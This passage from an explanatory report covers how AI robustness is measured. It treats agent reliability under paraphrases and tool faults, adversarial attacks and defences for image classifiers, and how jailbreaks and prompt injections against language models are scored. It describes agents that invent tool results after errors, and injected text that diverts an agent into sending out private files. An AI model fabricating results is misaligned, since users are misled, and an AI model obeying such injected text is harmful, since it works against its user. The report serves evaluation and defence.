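Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases. The researchers removed very short versions but do not describe checking whether the others kept the full meaning. GAIA marks answers strictly, so if a paraphrase drops a detail about the answer's format, a good answer can be marked wrong. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the judges' checks removed 23 of 285 rewrites, or 8%. If 8% of the GAIA paraphrases had lost something essential, even a perfectly robust agent would have scored about 0.92.

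### Why tool faults did so little harm

The fault test was milder than a probability of 0.2 suggests. After injecting a fault, the test software itself retried the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The fault reached the agent only if every retry failed:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about 2% of calls therefore ended in a fault. An agent that made 20 calls had a 65% chance of encountering none.

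Most of the faults were also easy to recognise, because 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, which all produce an explicit error. The agent can then try again or look elsewhere. Truncated and empty results, which an agent can mistake for real answers, made up 7% of faults, or about one call in 700.

Silent failures of this kind are harder to handle because the agent has no error to reflect on. If a search for a customer's bookings returns only two of the five, an agent may tell the customer that only two exist. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent results even after a clear error message, and that asking an agent to reflect on its work does not make recovery reliable.

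*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds faults in which a tool returns a wrong value in the right format. It models the faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. The paper concludes in its subtitle that scale does not bring fault tolerance.

Where a fault occurs also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes AgentChaos, a test that injects faults into the connection between an agent and its language model, which reduced success on the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points. The paper also cites work on agents that query databases, where recovery depended on detecting the failure and trying again, and raw error messages helped about as much as tailored advice.

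Rabanser and colleagues report high fault scores, which are good evidence that current agents cope with occasional, explicit errors but weak evidence about how they handle wrong data or long outages. A requirement for fault robustness should list the types of fault, how long each lasts, and how often each still reaches the agent after automatic retries.

### Variation between runs

Agents that can complete a task often fail at it on another attempt. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, then:

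outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task gets a consistency score of 1 if the agent completes it in all five runs, 0.36 if it completes it in four, and 0.04 if it completes it in three. A task that the agent fails in all five runs also scores 1, because the runs agree. The least accurate agent on GAIA, with 12.9% accuracy, therefore has a consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5, with 62.8% accuracy, has a consistency of 0.60.

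Four readers independently pointed out that the formula in the first version of the paper was wrong. It divided one estimate of the variance by another, and for five runs with mixed results the ratio was always 1.25. Subtracting this from 1 gave −0.25, which the software set to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks.

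Agents also tend to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

A stricter measure, pass^5, counts only tasks that an agent completes in all five runs. An agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^5 of 90% if it always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100, but about 59% (0.9⁵) if it has an independent 90% chance of success in each run of every task. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a report on 18 models by the data company Toloka, ranks GPT-5.5 first, with 52% on routine business tasks.

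### What the ratio hides

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 72 with a paraphrase, so its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.90. The paraphrase may have made it fail eight tasks it had completed before and complete no new ones, or fail 18 and complete 10 new ones, changing 28 outcomes. The ratio is the same in both cases, but in the second, more than twice as many customers would find that a request had stopped working.

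Some of those 28 outcomes might have changed without a paraphrase. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is half of 1 − (2p − 1)². An outcome consistency of 0.60, like GPT-5.5's on GAIA, therefore implies that two runs disagree on at least 20% of tasks. For such an agent, about 20 of the 28 changes could be ordinary variation. To separate the effect of the paraphrase from this variation, testers need to run both the original and the paraphrase several times and compare success rates task by task.

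Capping the ratio at 1 introduces a small bias. Suppose paraphrases make no difference to an agent, but chance moves its measured ratio to 0.95 in half of tests and 1.05 in the other half. The recorded scores are 0.95 and 1.00, which average 0.975, so the agent looks slightly fragile. The cap also hides any improvement from paraphrasing.

A robustness ratio can also make a poor agent look good, which is another reason for a requirement to set a minimum accuracy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the 2024 model a robustness score of 0.98 but an accuracy of 20.5%.

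Averaging over paraphrases can also mislead. If an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks under each of five wordings but fails a different ten each time, only 50 tasks succeed under all five. The lower figure matters to a company whose customers word the same request differently.

### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that 24 months of new models improved accuracy much more than reliability. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rate on GAIA halved, from 47.5% to 23.8%, while the gap to a perfect reliability score shrank by less than a fifth, from 0.22 to 0.18.

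However, the overall score is a rough guide. Robustness makes up a third of it and had little room to rise, because it was already near its maximum, at 0.92 for the lowest-ranked agent and 0.94 for the highest. Predictability also depends partly on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always claims to be certain, its predictability equals its accuracy, so its score rises as it gets more tasks right, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

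Predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents. Some of the modest gain in reliability may therefore actually be a gain in accuracy. This supports the view that reliability lags behind accuracy, but it also means a buyer will learn more from the separate scores than from the overall score.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and that they tested only one scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) on each. They left out many data format changes that occur in practice, such as new versions of a tool's interface. Using temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The tests also exclude attacks such as prompt injection, so a high robustness score is not evidence that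 an agent can resist them.

### Does enough capability make the measure redundant?

Developers need to measure reliability separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can fail in very different ways. Users can send the tasks an agent fails on to a person if it always fails on the same kinds of task, but not if it fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a separate measure would add nothing for an agent with 100% accuracy, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. They reply that current agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

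The objection does become stronger as accuracy rises. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, and 0 at 50%. A separate measure of consistency is therefore most informative for agents with mid-range accuracy, which still include many of those in the Princeton tests.

An agent that completes every task in its original wording may still not be robust, because it could complete only 70% of the tasks when they are paraphrased. Developers could detect this drop by measuring accuracy across all the wordings, formats and faults they expect, but that would already be a robustness test, and they would still need separate results for each condition to find out which one causes the failures.

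The accuracy an agent needs depends on the stakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the study, suggest 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail 100 times a day at 99% accuracy, but once in ten days at 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach such levels. They note that a straight line through the results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. The tracker has no scores for models released after May 2026, so it cannot yet show whether they are right.

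## Adversarial inputs to classifiers: attacks, tests and certificates

An attacker searches for the changes that would harm an agent most. The Princeton tests used paraphrased requests and broken tools, but did not include such a search. Researchers have studied these searches longest in image classifiers, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly without a person noticing.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found a barely visible change for every image and network they tried. AlexNet, for example, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

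Random changes to an image do much less harm than changes designed to fool the classifier. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, designed changes with an average size of about 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) cut one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

The altered images also fooled networks they were not designed for. In one comparison, images designed to fool a simple classifier caused error rates of 36% and 27% on two neural networks, while random noise of the same size caused no errors. An attacker may therefore be able to use one model to develop an attack on another.

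### Why many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as rare "pockets" that random sampling seldom finds. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To raise the score, an attacker adds a small amount ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. With n inputs and weights of average size m:

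change in score = ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the weights have size 0.01 and the attacker changes each input by 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps of brightness, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, so the score typically moves by only 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. A classifier that scores the right answer 5 points higher would therefore misclassify the image under the attack but not under random noise of the same size.

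The attack is √n times as strong as the noise, so its advantage grows with image size. The ratio is about 388 here, but only 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that developers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each input should move to make the model's answer worse, and the attacker moves every input by ε in that direction:

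adversarial input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This single step made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on such images cut that error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% to 90%.

Attacks that take one linear step succeed, and plain linear classifiers are vulnerable too. Both facts are good evidence for the linear account, but it is incomplete, because later work found stronger attacks that take several steps and follow the curve of the loss.

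### Stating the threat model

A claim that a classifier resists attack has no definite meaning without a threat model. The threat model should cover what the attacker knows, what they can change, and how many times they can query the system. The table compares a common laboratory test with two invented examples.

| | Laboratory pixel test | Uploads to a photo filter | Sticker on a road sign |
|---|---|---|---|
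| Knowledge | The whole model and its defence | Only whether the filter accepts a picture | A similar model, free to download |
| Allowed change | Every pixel value, by at most 8 steps out of 255 | Anything that leaves the picture useful to its viewers | Anything inside the sticker, seen from many distances and angles |
| Queries | No limit | 100 before the site blocks the account | None |

The laboratory test is white-box, meaning that the attacker can see inside the model, whereas the photo filter faces a black-box attacker, who sees only the filter's outputs.

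Researchers usually measure the allowed change in one of two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it restricts their total size but allows a few large ones.

Query limits can stop some black-box attacks. An attacker who estimates the gradient by changing one input value at a time would need 150,529 queries for a single step on the image above, which would take over four hours at ten queries a second. Some other searches need fewer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, using only the probabilities the classifiers returned. Each search tried 22 images a round for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. A limit of 100 queries would stop both methods, but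 not an attacker who develops the attack on a similar model.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem. If L is the loss, S the set of allowed changes and θ the model's parameters, the developer's aim is:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) for δ in S ]

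The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change δ that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer one by finding parameters that keep this maximum loss low. The objective is the worst-case error defined earlier, except that a smooth loss replaces the count of mistakes so that a computer can calculate gradients.

For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α:

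next x = Π[ x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x) ]

After each step, Π moves the image back to the nearest one within the allowed limit. Adversarial training then uses this attack while the model learns:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the allowed limit.
3. Run several steps of PGD against the current model.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images, keeping the original labels.
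5. Repeat with the next batch.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack on each batch because the model keeps changing. With the seven steps of PGD that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), each update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one.

A fixed number of PGD steps might miss the change to the input that most increases the loss. To see how likely this was, the researchers started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that other gradient attacks would not do much better. Their evidence covers only the attacks they tried and does not prove the conjecture.

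Their results for one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 8 steps out of 255, show how far a score depends on the threat model:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, designed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, designed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| One step, with full access | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, with full access | 50.0% |
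| PGD, 20 steps, with full access | 45.8% |

A seller could truthfully report this network's accuracy under attack as either 86% or 46%, depending on the attack used, so a buyer needs to know which attack produced the figure.

At this limit, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to recognise the narrow set of images it produces but had no resistance to PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD instead, some small ones gave the same answer to every image, while larger ones learned to classify both ordinary and altered images.

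### Defences that passed weak tests

Many later defences scored well against PGD only because they made the gradients it relies on useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For example, a defence might round each brightness value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but PGD cannot find them.

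Athalye and colleagues showed how to get round each form of the problem:

- **Missing or wrong gradients**, as with rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged.
- **Random gradients**, when a defence randomly resizes or alters the image. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients**, when a defence runs a long loop of calculations. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not pass through the loop.

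They tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. Under the same kind of testing, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure they had reported.

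Some signs of the problem are visible in a developer's own results:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds harmful images that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger allowed change does not raise the attack success rate.

Each of these should be impossible if the attack is working properly. For instance, an attacker who can change the image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else. But a defence can pass all five checks and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checks do not cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as sufficient.

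Testing a defence requires an adaptive attack, designed against that defence by someone who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack will succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does. Developers also have little incentive to break their own defences, so buyers should prefer results from an independent team.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaders

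Adaptive attacks take expert time and differ from one defence to the next, which makes scores hard to compare. AutoAttack is a standard alternative that combines four white-box and black-box attacks and needs no tuning. *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack gave lower scores than the original publications for almost all the defences in a large study.

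An image counts as robust only if every attack in the set fails on it. In the leaderboard's software guide, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 images with one of their robust models. The model classifies 46 images correctly without an attack and 29 under a simple PGD attack. The first attack from AutoAttack leaves 27 correct, and the second fools the model on one more image, leaving 26 of the 50, or 52%.

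The leaderboard accepts only defences that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the designs that most often produced obfuscated gradients, so an AutoAttack score is less reliable for a defence that does not meet the rules.

Stronger attacks sometimes lower the scores of even accepted models. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack with many more restarts reduced this to 7.4%, which RobustBench lists as the best known figure. Four other defences with ordinary accuracy of about 90% keep between 0% and 1.4% under attack.

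The current leaders, with ordinary models for comparison, are:

| Test and L∞ limit | Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-70-16) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
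| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method has 44.04% accuracy under attack, and the best model now scores almost 30 percentage points higher. The best model trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. An attacker can still fool it on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, even though the images are tiny and there are only ten classes.

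The leading models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the ImageNet table may understate what is possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an L∞ result 11.4 points above the previous ImageNet record, achieved by training a very large model on a much bigger dataset. The leaderboard's model collection does not include that model.

Accuracy also falls quickly as the perturbation limit rises. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller CIFAR-10 network with PGD training had 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, barely better than guessing. A training method that needs less compute scored 40.2% at 8/255 but 0% at 16/255. A requirement should therefore state and justify the limit, and testers should try larger limits to find where the model fails.

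### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. They suggest that a model needs a more complicated boundary between categories to correctly classify every point around each image, not just the image itself.

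In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On clean images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, all under L∞ limits. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

These averages include many old models, which makes the gap look larger than it is for the best current ones. Bunzel also had to use a related design as the baseline for about half the models. Using only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points. Other choices make the gap look smaller. Some ImageNet baselines use older training recipes where better ones exist, and some robust models had extra training data.

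The CIFAR-10 leader trails the ordinary model in the table above by only 1.1 points, and the ImageNet leader is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but both leaders are much larger networks. Neither comparison shows how accurate the same network would be without adversarial training, given the same data and computing power. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered the ordinary error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%.

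Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers and all errors are equally serious, the CIFAR-10 leader has this advantage over the ordinary model:

73.7q − 1.1(1 − q) percentage points

The advantage is positive once q exceeds about 1.5%. For an average robust CIFAR-10 model, which loses 7.6 points of accuracy on unattacked inputs and keeps 53.4% accuracy under attack, the threshold is about 12%. For a photo filter under constant attack, q could exceed either threshold. If one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, a much smaller q would justify the loss of accuracy.

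A classifier that resists adversarial attacks may still perform poorly on images of bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. On average across all the corruptions in that test, however, adversarial training does help.

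### Formal verification

A certificate proves that a model is safe against a stated set of input changes. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better attack might succeed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), a draft of standard 24029-2, explains how to obtain a certificate with formal methods. The assessor describes the network as a mathematical function, states the property it must satisfy, and runs a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

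Abstract interpretation can prove that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. It can do this by replacing each input value with a range. Suppose a classifier answers "car" when the score 2a − b is positive. An image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 scores 0.6. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, which proves that the answer is always "car". If the attacker can change each value by up to 0.3, the inputs a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 give a score of −0.3, which is a counterexample.

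Inconclusive results arise because ranges don't record how the values of different units are related. Suppose two units always have the same value, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks only a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for each unit computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the range for a deep network may be too wide to prove anything.

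Solvers can avoid this by working through the network's possible states exactly, but the number of states grows very quickly. A common type of unit outputs either zero or its input, depending on the input's sign. If 30 of these units could each be in either state, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Solvers can eliminate many combinations at once, but according to the draft, formal methods can have problems with scale.

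Most proofs are also local, meaning they cover changes to one particular image. In ISO/IEC's example, a proof might show that a picture of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees, but it guarantees nothing about other pictures. A global proof covers every possible input, but the assessor must first define which inputs are valid. The draft considers this practical for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a clear meaning, and harder for systems whose individual inputs, such as pixels, have no clear meaning.

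Classifiers with provable robustness have so far been much less accurate. RobustBench includes a small verified CIFAR-10 network with 44.73% accuracy on clean images. It provably classifies 32.24% of the test images correctly under any perturbation of up to 8/255, and it classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, which are only 0.4 percentage points apart. For the top-ranked model, the attack result of 73.71% is only an upper bound. Buyers who need a guarantee must accept the lower accuracy, but most would reasonably choose the top-ranked model.

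### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee instead. It works with much larger networks because it treats the classifier as a black box. Croce and colleagues have doubts about random defences but make an exception for the version by Cohen and colleagues (2019), because it has provable guarantees.

The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, no change with an L2 distance below R can alter the result:

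R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, and a probability of 0.90 gives 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a share p of the cloud gets the winning label. Moving the image moves the whole cloud. The winning label's share falls fastest if a flat boundary separates it from the other labels and the attacker moves the image straight towards that boundary. After a move of distance r, the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half when r reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Any other arrangement of labels leaves the winning label with at least as large a share.

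More noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.80, the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 0.84.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it from samples, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule used earlier for test sizes puts p above 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to only about 2.0, an increase of less than half for a hundred times the computation. Both sample sizes take too long for a system that must answer in milliseconds.

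### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the kind of change named in it. An attacker who can move all 150,528 inputs of an image by 4/255 can produce an L2 distance of about 6.1. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their inputs by an average of 0.5 produces a distance of at least 43. Both distances are far beyond a certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate remains true but offers no protection against either attack.

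Adversarial training can also give less protection against kinds of change that were not used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained against L∞ changes, was also considerably resistant to L2 changes, but Athalye and colleagues cite work in which such training gave only limited robustness to other kinds of change. Testers should therefore include at least one kind of change that the developer did not train against.

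A stable answer can still be wrong, so developers should report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified to the stated radius.

Text raises a further difficulty because replacing a word is not a small change in any obvious sense. ISO/IEC's draft notes that the attributes of language, such as the words in a sentence, need not be numbers. An assessor can list permitted synonyms and check every combination, but five choices for each of 20 words produce about 95 trillion sentences. Large language models have this problem too, and their networks are far bigger than those that formal methods handle well.

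### Stickers, edited uploads and real attackers

One objection to this research is that real attackers have little reason to make tiny pixel changes. Someone uploading a banned picture does not care whether it looks identical to the original, and may find it easier to crop it, mirror it or write across it than to calculate a gradient. Croce and colleagues defend the field, but they list security as only one of six uses for robustness to small changes, which gives the objection some support. The other uses include making models easier to interpret and better at new tasks.

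The objection is correct about what a good score means, since a filter that resists pixel changes of 8/255 may still fail when someone flips the picture. But it is a weaker reason to ignore a bad score. Attackers who can upload any file can make tiny changes too, so a model that fails on those changes already fails part of the realistic test.

An attacker who targets a classifier through a camera cannot set individual pixels. The attacker's changes must still work after printing and across different distances, viewing angles and lighting. This makes some laboratory attacks unrealistic, but the attacker can also make large, visible changes that the laboratory limit excludes. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey, describes a method by Brown and colleagues for printing stickers that fool a classifier. An attacker can make a sticker work from many positions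 by averaging the gradient over simulated distances and angles, as Athalye and colleagues did over a defence's random changes.

Such results show that physical attacks are possible, but not how often they happen. The scores above do not show this either, because they come from researchers attacking models on public test images. To learn the frequency, an operator has to check records of rejected uploads, repeated near-identical queries and damaged signs. A useful test for a road-sign camera would put printed stickers of a stated size on real signs and photograph them at the distances and speeds at which the camera is meant to work. A useful test for a photo filter would combine small pixel changes with the edits that users already try.

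Reznik and colleagues also went beyond small changes, using an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers gave different answers. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices for its own pictures only 49% to 51% of the time, while a person's choice matched that of the majority of other participants about 86% of the time.

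The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree and a person has to side with one of them, their agreement rates add up to 100%. Two other results are more informative. No classifier did clearly better than the rest, and 17 other robust models, which were not used to create the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people on the same pictures. Resistance to tiny changes did not make these models classify images as people do.

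Multimodal models, which take both images and text, give attackers more targets. An attacker with access to the parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a whole sentence, and use PGD to make the model describe a weapon as an umbrella. RobustBench covers only image classification, so it has no scores for these models. Attacks would probably cause large losses even without gradients. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues described earlier, making the same change to every image lowered one model's score by 34 points, and an attacker who could choose the most harmful change for each image would do at least as much damage.

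## Measuring attacks on language models and agents

Most attacks on language models use ordinary text and need no gradients or altered pixels, so anyone who can use a chatbot or publish a web page can try one. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, that divert the model from its user's task.

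| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The model's own user | Someone who controls a page, email or file that the model reads |
| Aim | Help that the developer wants the model to refuse | An action the user never asked for, such as sending out private files |
| Who is harmed | Usually other people, such as the victims of a fraud | Usually the user or the user's employer |

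Some protections work against prompt injections or jailbreaks, but not both. For example, a confirmation request such as "Send these files to this address?" can stop a prompt injection if the user reads it, because the user is the victim and wants the attack to fail. It doesn't prevent a jailbreak, since a user who is trying to jailbreak the model will approve any request.

Organisations use different names for these attacks. NIST also calls prompt injection through outside material "agent hijacking". Some developers use "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the rules of the company that runs a chatbot. The victim may then be the company, such as an airline whose agent grants a refund that the airline's policy forbids.

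### Why text can hijack a model

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and the model learns in training to follow the rules and treat the page as information. Like anything else a model learns, this behaviour can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Programmers once faced a similar problem with databases, where a customer could type a command into a field meant for a name. They solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs what is in the name field. A language model has no such separation, and adding one would be hard because a useful assistant has to let what it reads affect what it does. If a user asks an agent to follow the directions in a colleague's email, the agent should follow those but not directions in other emails. Designers can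 limit the damage from injected text, but the model still has to tell which directions to follow.

Some attackers reuse fixed templates that disguise a forbidden request, for example as a cipher or role play. Others adapt by rewording the request after each refusal or working towards it over a long conversation, and they can automate this with another AI model.

In tests of leading models by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026), fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Testing only with known templates will therefore overstate a model's robustness.

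### What goes into an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, for a stated number of attempts. Testers start with a list of targets, each of which is a forbidden request or a harmful action they want an agent to take. If they allow k attempts at each target, then:

attack success rate at k attempts = targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds / all targets

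Some reports instead divide successes by attempts, which gives a lower figure. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 targets, and 20 attempts succeed, all on different targets. The success rate is 2% per attempt, but 20% of targets are compromised within ten attempts.

The result also depends on the attack set. Testers often collect attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers may train newer models on similar ones. In a jailbreak test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat older GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the test gives some evidence about unfamiliar attacks. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.)

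A person or program must then judge whether each attack succeeded. This is fairly easy for attacks on agents, because software can check, for example, whether a payment went through. It is harder for jailbreaks, where the judge must decide whether an answer would really help someone do harm. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only publicly available general information. A strict judge and a lenient one could score the same answers very differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes slightly worse results on some of Anthropic's harmlessness tests, but suspects that the marking scheme often wrongly penalizes the model.

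The judge's errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of safe answers as successful attacks, and these errors are independent, a model that never fails will have a measured attack success rate of 26% at 15 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁵). A person should therefore check the successes that an automated judge reports.

Testers also need to score the system on ordinary tasks with the same safeguards switched on, because an email agent that refuses to open any email is immune to injected instructions but useless.

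### How repeated attempts change the result

If each attempt at a target has an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack on a model has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts on the same target will succeed at least once 87% of the time. But a model can also have a 2% attack success rate because attacks always succeed on 2% of targets and never on the rest, so 100 attempts per target still succeed on only 2% of targets. A test with one attempt per target can't distinguish these two models, although the first is far more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

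Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. If target i has its own probability pᵢ, and attempts at it are independent, then:

attack success rate at k attempts = average over targets of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

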